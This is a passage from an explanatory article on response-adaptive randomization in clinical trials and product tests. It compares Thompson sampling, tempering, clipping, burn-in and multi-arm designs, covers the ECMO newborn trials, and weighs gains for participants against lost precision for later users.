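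Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, used that second prior in simulations of trials with up to 200 participants. When both arms succeeded 25% of the time, Thompson sampling had a 43% chance of giving one particular arm over 20 more patients than the other, and about as many runs favored the other arm. Robertson and colleagues cite this work as showing up to a 43% chance of such an imbalance toward the inferior arm, but neither arm was inferior in those simulations, so the imbalance didn't worsen anyone's prospects. When the success rates were 25% and 35%, Thall and colleagues found a 13.8% chance that the inferior arm got over 20 more patients, almost exactly what Robertson and colleagues found.

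The two sets of simulations also differ in early stopping. Thall and colleagues end a trial as soon as the probability that one arm is better passes 0.99. This barely affects the risk of a wrong-way imbalance, because a trial that keeps assigning most people to the worse arm collects too little evidence about the better one to stop. But it reduces the average surplus of people on the better arm from 95 to 66, because the trials that end early are mostly those that were assigning more people to that arm.

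Their results also allow the comparison behind Begg's complaint, between Thompson sampling and an equal split that can stop early. With the same stopping rule, an average of 67 people got the worse arm under equal allocation and 48 under Thompson sampling. That difference of 19 people amounts to about two more successes, whereas Thompson sampling gained five over an equal split without early stopping. But the stopping rule is so loose that about a quarter of equal-allocation trials end with a declared winner when the arms are identical. With a stricter rule that has four planned looks at the data, 90 people got the worse arm under equal allocation.

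### Does the risk matter most where it costs least?

Robertson and colleagues point out that imbalance toward the worse arm is most likely when the arms are nearly the same, which is when it does the least harm. If the success rates differ by one percentage point, putting all 200 people on the worse arm loses one success compared with an equal split. When the difference was larger, with success rates of 25% on the worse arm and above about 40% on the better one, coin tossing was more likely than any of the adaptive rules to produce a clear imbalance toward the worse arm. With the better arm at 45%, Thompson sampling produced such an imbalance 3.2% of the time.

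In *A burn-in(g) question*, Tang, Baas and colleagues (2025) calculated these probabilities exactly instead of simulating them, using uniform priors. With 240 participants and a difference of at least 20 points, the risk was below 1%. This is much lower than 3.2%, probably in large part because the prior is milder. With 60 participants and a difference of 10 points, the risk averaged as much as 20%. Tang and colleagues caution against reading too much into that number, since equal allocation always puts half of the participants on the worse arm, and a 20% chance of putting 55% or more there may not be much worse. That depends on how far above 55% the bad runs go, so they recommend calculating the risk for several margins.

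The reply is correct for very small and very large differences but weaker in between. If survival differs by 10 percentage points between the arms, adaptive allocation could save up to ten more of 200 patients than an equal split would, but Thompson sampling can fail to detect a difference that small.

Whether the risk should count against the rule depends on who is choosing. The average of 65 successes already includes the bad runs. A patient deciding whether to join, without knowing how many others will join first, has a 26% chance of getting the worse arm under Thompson sampling and 50% under equal allocation. Whether other participants would share the same bad luck makes no difference to that patient, but it does matter to a hospital or company that will run the scheme only once.

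### Tempering

Tempering pulls every allocation probability towards one half. If q is the current probability that arm A is better, the next participant gets A with probability

qᶜ / (qᶜ + (1 − q)ᶜ).

This is the adjustment described earlier, which turns a q of 0.90 into an allocation probability of 0.75 when c is one half. At that setting, q has to reach 0.988 before the allocation probability reaches 0.90.

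Designers can also let c grow during the trial, so that allocation stays closest to equal early on, when there is least evidence. A common choice for participant number i is c = i/(2n), which starts near zero and ends at one half. If q were 0.90 throughout a 200-person trial, participant 20 would get A with probability 0.53, participant 100 with probability 0.63 and the last participant with probability 0.75.

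In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, fixing c at one half reduces Thompson sampling's gain by about a fifth. With 200 participants, the rising c reduces the gain by about half, but the worst fortieth of runs are then no worse than under coin tossing. At least 114 people are on the worse arm in those runs, compared with at least 191 under unmodified Thompson sampling. The smaller gain may well be worthwhile for a team that will run only one trial. Thall and colleagues found the same pattern with early stopping. The fixed c cut the risk of an imbalance toward the worse arm from 13.8% to 6.9%, and the average surplus on the better arm from 66 people to 37. The rising c cut the risk to 2.8% and the surplus to 21.

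Some rules hardly adapt. In the 200-person trial, randomised play-the-winner reduced the risk to about 1% but produced only one more success than equal allocation.

### Clipping and burn-in

Clipping limits the possible gain, and a designer can calculate that limit in advance. If every allocation probability has to stay between L and 1 − L, then on average at most a share 1 − L of participants can get the better arm, and the gain can't exceed (1 − 2L) × nd/2. Limits of 0.1 and 0.9 allow up to 80% of the nd/2 ceiling, and limits of 0.25 and 0.75 allow up to half. Clipping also keeps assigning participants to the arm that is behind, so the test can still reveal an early mistake. It does little at the very beginning. In the earlier worked example, Thompson sampling moved to 0.83 after two results, which limits of 0.1 and 0.9 would have allowed.

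A burn-in limits the gain in a similar way. If a fraction f of the participants take part before adaptation starts, the gain can't exceed (1 − f) × nd/2. The two limits multiply, so a trial that uses a fifth of its participants for a burn-in and then clips at 0.1 and 0.9 can reach at most 64% of nd/2, even if the burn-in always identifies the better arm.

A short burn-in lowers the risk to participants and gives up little of the possible gain. When Thall and colleagues allocated the first 20 of 200 people equally, the risk of a wrong-way imbalance under Thompson sampling fell from 13.8% to 8.4%, while the maximum gain fell only from 10 successes to 9. Tang and colleagues found that a very short burn-in can even be better than none. With 60 participants and a difference of 10 points, the average share on the better arm was highest when the trial began with one person on each arm. The outcomes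 from those two people make the rule slightly less likely to start by favoring the worse arm.

The main reason for a long burn-in is statistical. Tang and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, a burn-in of a quarter of the trial's size on each arm, because shorter ones can make some common tests produce false positives too often. This uses half of all participants and so halves the possible gain. In one of their examples, a team plans for 240 participants and a 20-point difference, and wants at least 80% power and less than a 5% risk of a wrong-way imbalance. The team needs a burn-in of 63 people on each arm. The power requirement determines that length, since the risk of imbalance is already close to zero. With this burn-in, the trial can achieve at most 11 of the 24 possible extra successes.

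A trial can end before its adaptive rule changes any patient's chance of receiving either treatment. This happened in ARREST, a trial that Tang and colleagues reanalyse. It compared standard resuscitation after cardiac arrest with resuscitation using ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The plan allowed for 150 patients in groups of 30, with allocation probabilities kept between 0.25 and 0.75. The first group was split equally between the treatments. After that group, the probability that ECMO was better was 0.9861, just above the stopping threshold of 0.986, so the trial ended. Early stopping, rather than adaptive allocation, spared later patients the worse treatment.

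These limits also help explain why experts have disagreed about the size of the gain. According to Thall and colleagues, Korn and Freidlin's critical 2011 article found "modest to no benefit" for patients in the trial. Korn and Freidlin studied a design with 140 participants, a rising c, and no allocation probability above 0.8. At a 10-point difference, that design could gain at most 4.2 successes. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that Berry rejected their conclusion. Giovagnoli (2023), in *Is Response-Adaptive Randomization a "Good Thing" or Not in Clinical Trials?*, considers the arguments so far inconclusive and some of the simulation studies unconvincing. A simulated gain is hard to interpret without the ceiling and the restrictions on the rule.

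### Allowing for a tie

Pawel and Held (2026), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, object that tempering and clipping are ad hoc, because the adjusted probabilities no longer represent what anyone believes about the arms. They trace the instability to an assumption in Thompson sampling itself, which treats it as certain that one arm is better. Their version gives some prior probability to a tie. The next participant then gets arm A with probability

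P(A is better) + ½ P(the arms are equal),

where both probabilities take account of the results so far. A prior probability of zero for a tie gives Thompson sampling, and a prior probability of one gives equal allocation.

After the eight results in the earlier worked example, Thompson sampling gave A an allocation probability of 0.90. If a tie had a prior probability of 0.5, those results would reduce the probability of a tie only to 0.39, and A's allocation probability would be 0.74. If the prior probability of a tie were 0.75, A's allocation probability would be 0.64.

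This adjustment fades as evidence of a real difference accumulates, so the allocation can still approach 100%, whereas tempering with a fixed c applies the same formula however much evidence there is. If the arms are equally good, the allocation returns to 50%, which Pawel and Held prove for normally distributed outcomes. Under Thompson sampling, it keeps fluctuating. Returning to 50% helps the analysis more than the participants, who lose nothing by getting either arm.

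Pawel and Held simulated the same success rates and trial sizes as Robertson and colleagues. With a prior probability of 0.75 for a tie between the arms, their new rule performed much like Thompson sampling with both a rising c and clipping at 0.1 and 0.9. Imbalances toward the worse arm became less common. The success rate also fell, but in most settings it stayed above that of equal allocation. In the larger trials, the new rule produced more successes than the tempered and clipped one because it had no fixed limit on the allocation probabilities.

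Cautious allocation can harm participants when one arm is much better. In the 1985 ECMO trial, the first baby received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The next ten all received ECMO and survived. Pawel and Held calculate that these results make it 99% probable that ECMO was better if a tie is impossible, but only 86% probable if a tie had a prior probability of one half. Later trials confirmed that ECMO works, so a rule that allowed for a tie would probably have given more babies the less effective treatment.

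### Average over the differences that might exist

The simulations assume a known difference, but a team running a real experiment doesn't know it. A forecast of the gain should average over the differences the team considers plausible. Suppose the worse arm succeeds 25% of the time, there are 200 participants, and the team gives a 50% chance to no difference, 30% to a difference of 10 points and 20% to one of 20 points. Thompson sampling gains 0, 5 and 15 successes in these cases, an average of 4.5. With a rising c, the gains are 0, 3 and 9, an average of 2.7. A team that planned only for the 20-point difference would forecast 15 extra successes with Thompson sampling, more than three times the average.

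## Weigh that gain against lost precision and later users

An adaptive test can add people to the leading arm only by taking them from the other one, and the smaller group limits how precisely the test can estimate the difference between the arms. If outcomes are equally variable on both arms, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

1/N₀ + 1/N₁.

With 100 people on each arm, this comes to 0.020. With 180 on one arm and 20 on the other, it comes to 0.056, about 2.8 times as much. The 200 people then provide only as much information as 72 people split equally between the arms.

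| Share on the larger arm | Variance compared with an equal split | Equal split with the same precision as 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 200 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 192 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 168 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 128 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 72 |
| 95% | 5.26 | 38 |

The loss of precision is small until about 70% of participants are on one arm, and then it grows quickly. Extra participants don't necessarily make up for it. Viele (2026), a statistician at Berry's consulting firm, points out in *Response Adaptive Randomization* that 300 people on one arm and 50 on the other give a less precise estimate than 100 on each.

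An adaptive rule also splits people differently each time it runs, so its average split understates the loss of precision. In the 200-person simulations by Robertson and colleagues, Thompson sampling put 74% of participants on the better arm on average, a split that would lose about a fifth of the information an even split provides. But at least one run in forty left five people or fewer on the worse arm, which makes the comparison about as precise as an evenly split test of 20 people.

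### The most precise split is not always equal

The table assumes that outcomes vary equally on both arms. With yes/no outcomes, the standard deviation on an arm with success rate p is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at 50%. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the most precise estimate of a difference comes from groups whose sizes are proportional to their standard deviations. The share on arm 1 should then be

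√(p₁(1 − p₁)) / [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))].

Neyman's ratio takes no account of how the participants fare. In 2001 William Rosenberger and colleagues looked for the split that produces the fewest failures among all those that reach a given precision. They minimised (1 − p₀)N₀ + (1 − p₁)N₁ while holding the variance fixed, which gives arm 1 a share of

√p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁).

This failure-minimising ratio always favours the better arm, whereas Neyman's favours whichever arm has the success rate closer to 50%.

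| Success rates | Share on the better arm, Neyman | Share on the better arm, failure-minimising |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 58% | 59% |
| 25% and 35% | 52% | 54% |
| 65% and 75% | 48% | 52% |
| 80% and 95% | 35% | 52% |

The two ratios favour different arms when the success rates add up to more than 100%. When success is rare, as with clicks on an advertisement, the ratios are nearly equal, and assigning somewhat more people to the better arm serves both aims.

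Neither ratio changes much in most tests. With success rates of 25% and 35%, Neyman's split reaches the same precision as an equal one with 0.2% fewer people, which is one or two people out of 654. At 80% and 95%, it needs 8% fewer people but produces 8% more failures, because it puts most of them on the worse arm. The most precise split also depends on how the team measures the difference. If the team estimates the log odds ratio, a common alternative to the simple difference in rates, the most precise split at 80% and 95% puts 65% of people on the better arm instead of 35%.

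So an equal split is not always the most precise, but it is usually close. Thompson sampling skews allocation far more than either ratio, assigning about 85% of people to the better arm in the 654-person trial.

### Korn and Freidlin's comparison, and two replies

A fair comparison has to account for the precision an adaptive rule gives up. Korn and Freidlin's 2011 article, *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization: Is It Useful?*, does this by comparing designs with the same power. In one case, the standard treatment works for 20% of patients and the new one for 40%, and the trial accepts a 10% type I error rate. Equal allocation needs 132 patients, of whom 92.4 fail to respond on average. Under two versions of the tempered Thompson rule, the averages are 92.9 and 93.5. Each patient has a better chance of responding under the adaptive rule, about 33% against 30%, but the trial needs more patients.

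Korn and Freidlin therefore recommended equal allocation, or a fixed 2:1 ratio if patients would join much faster for a better chance of getting the new treatment.

A poor choice of adaptive rule might explain their result. Yuan and Yin (2011), in *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, checked this by calculating the largest reduction in failures that any rule could achieve at equal power, without early stopping. With success rates of 20% and 40%, the limit is about 3%, or roughly 90 failures instead of 92.4. When the new treatment's success rate is up to one and a half times the old one's, the limit is typically below 1%. At 25% and 35%, their formula gives 0.7%, so the best possible rule would avoid about three of the 458 failures in the 654-person trial. Thompson sampling produces 24 extra successes in a trial of that size, but it gives a less precise answer.

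Hongjian Zhu, William Rosenberger and Feifang Hu wrote a more favourable reply in 2011, but they missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters, and it appeared only in January 2026. They object that Korn and Freidlin tested only one adaptive procedure. For each of four designs, Zhu and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials at a time, changing the sample size until the design reached 80% power, and then counted the failures. They added a rule by Hu and Zhang that steers allocation towards a chosen ratio, here the one that minimises failures.

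| Success rates | Equal | Fixed 2:1 | Thall–Wathen (tempered Thompson) | Hu–Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 35% | 219 people, 159 failures | 240 people, 168 failures | 218 people, 152 failures | 210 people, 150 failures |
| 30% and 60% | 68 people, 37.4 failures | 76 people, 38.0 failures | 70 people, 34.6 failures | 66 people, 34.5 failures |
| 40% and 65% | 97 people, 46.1 failures | 111 people, 48.1 failures | 102 people, 43.7 failures | 93 people, 42.6 failures |

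In all three cases, the Hu–Zhang rule needs the fewest people and produces the fewest failures. It assigns only 56% to 59% of people to the better arm. The fixed 2:1 ratio, Korn and Freidlin's fallback, does worst.

These reductions in failures look too large, however. In the first row, the Hu–Zhang rule avoids nine failures out of 159, or nearly 6%, while Yuan and Yin's formula gives a limit of about 2%, or three failures. The other two rows also exceed the limit. Simulation error could explain part of the gap, since the sample size needed for 80% power is uncertain by two or three people in each cell, and the formula is only approximate in small trials. The adaptive designs may also have gained power by producing more false positives, but Zhu and colleagues don't report type I error rates, so readers can't check this. Their results are good evidence that a mild adaptive rule need not reduce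 power, but weaker evidence that it avoids nine failures.

Sofia Villar, who edited the letter for publication, adds a closing section on how much Korn and Freidlin's verdict depends on their assumptions. Their simulations include no case where the standard treatment is better, which does happen in large trials. In their smaller trials, Neyman's ratio and the failure-minimising ratio both favoured the new treatment, but in their larger ones the two ratios favoured different treatments. Korn and Freidlin also left out early stopping.

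### An equal test that stops early

In *Worth Adapting?*, Lee, Chen and Yin (2012) ran the comparison with and without early stopping. They required 90% power to tell 20% from 40% and allowed a 10% type I error rate. Their mild rule is Thompson sampling with c rising to one half, and their strong rule raises c quickly towards 1. Both rules keep every allocation probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Design | No early stopping | With early stopping (average) |
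|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 134 people, 93.8 failures | 84 people, 59.4 failures |
| Mild adaptive rule | 140 people, 93.1 failures | 87 people, 59.9 failures |
| Strong adaptive rule | 184 people, 117.5 failures | 110 people, 71.5 failures |

Early stopping reduces the number of failures in the equal trial by 34, while mild adaptation without early stopping reduces it by less than one. But checking the data repeatedly requires a stricter threshold, which raises the maximum size of the equal trial from 134 to 190. Few trials run that long when the difference is real.

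The people whom a smaller trial never enrols still need treatment, so Lee and colleagues also extended every trial to the same number of people. They gave everyone left over the winning treatment, or the standard treatment if the trial found no winner. Counted this way, the strong rule produces about seven more successes than equal allocation among 184 people without early stopping, and about four more among 274 people with it.

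The strong rule does best when one arm is far better. When the arms' success rates are 20% and 80%, the strong rule and equal allocation both stop after about 23 people, but the strong rule has 9.2 failures and equal allocation has 11.3. The strong rule does badly when the arms are the same, needing 238 people on average to finish, compared with 163 under equal allocation.

In these simulations, participants benefit mostly from the test ending promptly, and an equal split usually ends it with fewer people.

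### The ECMO trials

The trial that kept adaptive allocation out of medicine for years tested ECMO on newborns with severe respiratory failure at the University of Michigan. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports the trial, which enrolled babies who the researchers estimated had at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional treatment. The researchers had already treated 40 dying babies of similar weight with ECMO, and 28 had survived. They felt obliged to run a randomised trial but didn't want to deny half the babies a treatment that might save their lives. Each baby's outcome was usually clear within days, so the results could guide the next assignment.

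The statisticians used the randomised play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, they draw a ball, assign its treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other. Random assignment ends when they have added ten balls of one kind.

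| Baby | ECMO balls : conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO, survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Conventional, died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO, survived |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | 80% | ECMO, survived |
| 5 to 10 | 5 : 1, rising to 10 : 1 | 83%, rising to 91% | ECMO, all survived |
| 11 and 12 | Random assignment over | 100% | ECMO, both survived |

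One of the 11 babies on ECMO had a brain haemorrhage that caused severe damage.

The urn scheme can easily produce a split this lopsided. If ECMO always saved the baby and conventional treatment always failed, the urn would gain an ECMO ball after every baby, and the chance that at most one of the first ten got conventional treatment would be 36%. The chance that none did would be 9%, which would leave nothing to compare ECMO with. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that two or three balls of each kind would have been a better start. Starting with three of each would lower the 36% chance to 13%.

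Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study proved ECMO's superiority. Critics replied that the claim depended on a single comparison baby, who was also the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its babies survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes how Ware and medical colleagues in Boston concluded that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO and ran a second trial.

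Their design began with equal allocation in blocks of four. Once four babies had died on one treatment, every later baby would get the other. When the fourth baby died on conventional treatment, ten babies had received it and nine had received ECMO. None of the nine had died. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and one of them died.

In a comment printed with Ware's article on the second trial, Berry argued that assigning more babies to conventional treatment was unethical because the Michigan results and the historical record had already shown ECMO's benefit. But the historical record turned out to be an uncertain guide. At the two Boston hospitals, 11 of 13 babies with severe disease (85%) had died in 1982 and 1983, whereas four of the ten babies given conventional treatment in the trial died. Berry thought that the Michigan babies had been sicker. The numbers are too small to rule out chance,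 and Ware acknowledges that the historical figure may have been too pessimistic.

Ware also found that an ordinary trial with ten babies on each treatment would have been large enough to detect the difference the team expected. The team had avoided that design because eight or more of the ten babies on conventional treatment might have died.

The question remained unsettled in Britain until *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reported on 185 babies from 55 hospitals. The trial referred about half the babies for ECMO, continued conventional care for the rest, and stopped early on the advice of its monitoring committee. Of the 93 babies referred for ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the other 92. At the ECMO group's death rate, about 30 of those 92 would have died. *Our study 20 years on* (Macrae and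 Field, 2016) says that the poor quality of the two early American trials had held back the wider use of ECMO.

An equal split of the 12 Michigan babies would have put five more on conventional treatment. At the death rate the team expected, about four of those five would have died. If five of the six babies on conventional treatment had died and all six on ECMO had survived, chance alone would produce a result favouring ECMO that strongly less than 1% of the time. That evidence might have persuaded more doctors sooner, but it might not have been enough, since doctors also worried about brain damage and cost, which a trial of 12 babies could not settle. Still, the urn rule protected a few babies in Michigan and left doctors elsewhere with little evidence to guide the treatment of the far larger number of babies who came later.

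### A million later users

The same conflict is easier to quantify for a product. Suppose that the current version succeeds with 25% of users and a new one with 35%, and that a million people will use whichever version the company chooses after a test on 654 people. An equal split would produce about 33 fewer successes during the test than giving all 654 people the new version.

The expected loss after the test depends on how the company decides. If it releases the new version only when the result is statistically significant, 80% power means a 20% chance of keeping the worse version. Each such mistake loses 100,000 successes, so the expected loss is 20,000. If the company instead releases whichever version is ahead at the end, it picks the worse one in only about one test in 400, because the true difference is 2.8 times the typical error. The expected loss is then about 250.

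Now suppose the test assigns 80% of the 654 people to the better version. This assumption is generous to adaptive rules, which can mistakenly assign more people to the worse version.

| | Equal split | 80% on the better version |
|---|---|---|
| Successes lost during the test | 33 | 13 |
| Expected loss afterwards, if the leader ships | 250 | 1,030 |
| Expected loss afterwards, if only a significant result ships | 20,000 | 36,000 |

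The uneven split gains 20 successes during the test but loses hundreds or thousands among later users. The gain and loss are equal at about 25,000 later users if the company ships whichever version is ahead, or about 1,200 if it requires statistical significance. With more later users than that, precision protects more people than adaptation does.

The decision rule matters much more here than the allocation. Releasing whichever version is ahead makes sense when the two cost the same to run and the test measures what users care about. If the versions are equally good, picking either one does no harm. Requiring a statistically significant difference before switching makes more sense when switching is expensive or the new version might have harms that the test doesn't measure, but the company should then run a test with more statistical power.

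A longer test reduces the total loss from about 283 successes to 67. With 1,200 people split equally, the test loses 60 successes, and shipping the leader afterward loses about seven more on average.

A team could also adapt the allocation and lengthen the test to make up for the lost precision. With 80% of people on the better version, 963 participants give the same precision as 654 split equally, and participants miss out on 19 successes instead of 33. Later users then face the same risk of a wrong decision, and participants do slightly better. But if only one user in ten takes part in the test, about 2,800 others will use the current version while the team recruits the extra 309 participants. If the new version is better, that delay means about 280 fewer successes, 20 times the number the uneven split saved.

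Lee and colleagues make a similar calculation for their early-stopping trials at 20% and 40%. The equal trial finishes with 26 fewer patients than the strongly adaptive one. If more than about 48 patients in all need treatment while the adaptive trial enrols those extra 26, the equal trial produces fewer failures overall. The adaptive trial therefore produces fewer failures only if it enrols more than about half of the patients who could use the treatment, and few trials in common diseases do.

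The trade-off changes if the bandit never stops, because there is no release decision to get wrong and every later user is also a participant. Thompson sampling keeps correcting its early mistakes, and Robertson and colleagues note that over a long enough run, no rule's total regret grows more slowly. A permanent bandit can serve a million users well without ever producing a precise estimate of the difference between the versions. That is a problem for anyone who needs the estimate for another purpose, such as a team deciding whether to build on the new version or a regulator asking how much worse the old one was.

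### When few people come afterwards

Precision is worth much less if few people are left to benefit from it. Suppose the 654 people are everyone who will ever need the treatment, again with success rates of 25% and 35%. Equal allocation throughout loses 33 successes, and Thompson sampling loses about 10.

Here too, a simpler design provides most of the same benefit. If it splits the first 140 people equally and gives the other 514 whichever arm is ahead, the expected loss is about 12. Lengthening the test to 200 people raises this only to about 13. Thompson sampling's remaining advantage is two or three successes, and nobody has to choose the length of the test without knowing how large the difference between the arms is.

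Specialists are most willing to adapt with two arms in this setting. Lee and colleagues suggest it for rare diseases, such as certain childhood cancers, where a trial may include most existing patients. Viele writes that his firm generally avoids adaptive allocation in two-arm trials because the operational and regulatory burden may outweigh the benefit, but makes exceptions when the treatment of participants matters most. His example is PROSpect, a trial in children with respiratory distress that makes two two-arm comparisons at once. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide, also finds that fixed or fairly restricted adaptive allocation may be preferable with two arms.

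A trial's size doesn't determine how many people its results will affect later. The Michigan trial had 12 babies, but its results mattered to every hospital that treated the condition. A test on 500 users of a popular assistant may determine what millions of people see, but if those 500 are all the users of an internal tool, there may be no later users.

### How far one rule can serve both aims

Keeping regret low limits how precisely the difference between the arms can be estimated. If N₀ people get the worse arm and the arms differ by d, the regret is dN₀. However many people get the better arm, the typical error in the estimated difference is at least σ₀/√N₀, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of outcomes on the worse arm. The error multiplied by the square root of the regret is therefore at least σ₀√d, so halving the smallest possible error requires four times the regret.

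If the two arms succeed 25% and 35% of the time, a trial needs at least 148 people on the worse arm to match the precision of the 654-person equal test. That means 15 fewer successes than if everyone had been on the better arm, compared with 33 fewer in the equal test. An ideal rule could save those 18 successes, but only by putting a very large number of people on the better arm.

In 2025, Simchi-Levi and Wang described this conflict more generally as a frontier along which an experimenter can reduce regret only by accepting less efficient inference, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues built on that work in 2026 with three rules that pursue both low regret and efficient inference. Two add extra sampling for precision to an existing bandit algorithm, such as Thompson sampling, through a fixed formula that engineers can add to a system they already run. The third recalculates the best allocation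 as results arrive. It generally performs best but takes more computing.

As the test grows, all three practical rules reduce the combined loss at the same rate as the best fixed allocation chosen with full knowledge of the arms. That rate is N^(−1/3), so halving the loss takes about eight times as many participants. An operator still has to decide how many lost successes a more precise estimate is worth.

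Lin and colleagues also study adaptation for precision alone. Their design starts with a pilot that splits people equally between the arms, estimates how much outcomes vary on each arm, and then assigns more people to the more variable one. They prove that this can beat equal allocation in modest samples when the arms differ enough in variability. With two arms and a yes/no outcome, there is usually little to gain. But if the outcome is spending per user and one version's standard deviation is three times the other's, Neyman's ratio reaches the same precision as equal allocation with 20% fewer people, although it assigns more of them to the more variable version, which may be the worse one.

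Even rules designed to improve precision can produce too many false positives in small trials. *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a rule aiming for Neyman's ratio with 50 participants had a type I error rate of 82.2% under a standard test.

Baas and colleagues instead use a computer to search for the allocation rule with the highest average power, subject to limits on false positives. They analyse the results with an exact test, which accounts for the allocation rule and keeps false positives within the limits even in small samples. Their best version, which also protects the share of people on the better treatment, had substantially more power than equal allocation and put more than half of the participants, on average, on that treatment.

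That is the strongest evidence that a two-arm design can help both participants and later users, though it comes from calculations, not a completed trial. The power is also an average over many possible pairs of success rates, so a team would need to compare the rule with an equal-allocation test that can stop early, using the success rates it expects.

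## Decide whether there are enough arms to justify adapting

With two arms, assigning more people to the leading arm leaves fewer in the only arm it can be compared with. With more arms, the extra people can come from an arm that has already done badly, so the change can both help participants and make the comparison between the better arms more precise.

The possible gain is also larger with more arms. Robertson and colleagues note that with a control and K new arms, equal allocation puts K/(K + 1) of participants on arms other than the best one, which is 50% with two arms in total, 80% with five and 95% with twenty. If one arm's success rate is higher than each of the others' by d, adapting can add at most nd × K/(K + 1) successes among n participants, compared with nd/2 when there are only two arms. The maximum gain is much smaller when several arms are nearly as good as the best, because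 few participants then lose much by missing it.

A hypothetical trial has 250 participants, a control and four new arms. One new arm succeeds with 40% of people, and each of the other four arms, including the control, succeeds with 20%. Equal allocation would give 60 successes, and assigning everyone to the best arm would give 100. In an adaptive version, the team would look at the results after 125 people, drop the new arms that are doing worst, and split the other 125 people equally among the arms that remain.

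| Plan after 125 people | Average successes | Chance of keeping the good arm | Typical error in its comparison with the control, if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all five arms | 60 | 100% | 8.9 points |
| Keep the control and the best two new arms | 63 | 96% | 7.7 points |
| Keep the control and the best new arm | 66 | 86% | 6.8 points |

Keeping only one new arm is hasty because it drops the good arm in one test out of seven. With an equal split to the end, the good arm would finish ahead of the other new arms about 97% of the time. Keeping two is better because it makes the comparison with the control as precise as an equal trial with a third more people, with a 4% risk of dropping the good arm.

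### Why the simulations disagree

In *A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials*, Wathen and Thall (2017) tested four adaptive rules with the same five success rates. Every simulated trial began with ten people on each arm, then dropped any new arm with less than a 1% probability of beating the control by 20 points. For each rule, they set the threshold for selecting an arm so that a trial with no good arm would wrongly select one 5% of the time.

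| Rule after the burn-in | Good arm selected, 250 people | Good arm selected, 500 people | Average on the good arm (of 250) | Average on the control (of 250) | Control group in the thinnest 2.5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 66% | 85% | 70 | 72 | 37 or fewer |
| Thompson sampling | 44% | 53% | 152 | 23 | 10 |
| Tempered, c = 1/2 | 46% | 67% | 123 | 34 | 11 or fewer |
| Tempered, c rising to 1/2 | 48% | 77% | 132 | 31 | 12 or fewer |
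| Clipped at 0.1 and 0.9 | 67% | 87% | 127 | 35 | 23 or fewer |

Three of the adaptive rules are much worse than equal allocation at selecting the good arm, even though they give it far more people. Wathen and Thall explain that these rules settle on the good arm very early and leave too few people on the control to show that the good arm is better.

The average size of the control group can't fully explain how often a rule selects the good arm. Clipping puts an average of 35 people on the control and selects the good arm 67% of the time, while tempering with c = 1/2 puts 34 there and selects it only 46% of the time. Clipping rarely leaves fewer than 23 people on the control, but in unlucky runs tempering can leave about 11. A control group that small can do badly by chance and make a useless arm look good, which is probably why rules that allow one needed a stricter selection threshold.

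Based on the average group sizes, the clipped rule produces about 74 successes, compared with about 63 under equal allocation, and it has the same chance of selecting the good arm. In two-arm tests, it is rarely possible to gain 11 successes without losing power.

The advantage shrinks when the arms' success rates are closer together. With rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, clipping produces about 81 successes rather than 75, but selects the best arm 61% of the time rather than 66%. Wathen and Thall think real trials may look more like this.

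Wathen and Thall also ran trials with five new arms and no control, selecting an arm only if it was very probably the best of the five. With one good arm, all four adaptive rules selected it more often than equal allocation did (78% to 82%, against 75%). This supports the idea that the harm in the other trials came from assigning too few people to the control. With evenly spaced success rates, no rule selected the best arm more than 26% of the time with 250 people, or 39% with 500. They conclude that leaving out the control may waste resources, though this matters less to a team that will adopt whichever arm is ahead.

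Other researchers asked a different question and got more favourable results. In *A comparison of bayesian adaptive randomization and multi-stage designs* (2013), Wason and Trippa found that adaptive ratios and arm dropping were each more efficient than a multi-arm trial with no interim looks. They also found, in a 2014 paper that Robertson and colleagues cite, that adaptive ratios could have more power than arm dropping when exactly one treatment works. But Korn and Freidlin, with four arms, and Lee and colleagues, with three, found that adaptive ratios did worse than equal allocation.

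"Power" can also mean different things when there are several arms. It can be the chance of finding any difference between the arms, of showing that the best arm beats the control, or of finding every arm that works. Robertson and colleagues describe three-arm designs that gained two to four percentage points of power to detect some difference between the arms. But in some settings, such designs are poor at showing that a particular arm beats the control. A team has to decide which kind of power it needs before it can use a simulation.

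### Protect the control arm

Viele describes a common way to adapt without assigning too few people to the control arm. The designer fixes the control's share for the whole trial. At each interim analysis, the team calculates the probability that each new arm is the best of the new arms, and divides the remaining places among them in proportion to those probabilities. If an arm's share falls below a chosen minimum, its places go to the other new arms.

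Suppose the control keeps one third of the places and the minimum share is 5%.

| Arm | Probability of being the best new arm | Share before the minimum | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 33% | 33% |
| A | 0.60 | 40% | 42% |
| B | 0.25 | 17% | 18% |
| C | 0.10 | 7% | 7% |
| D | 0.05 | 3% | 0% |

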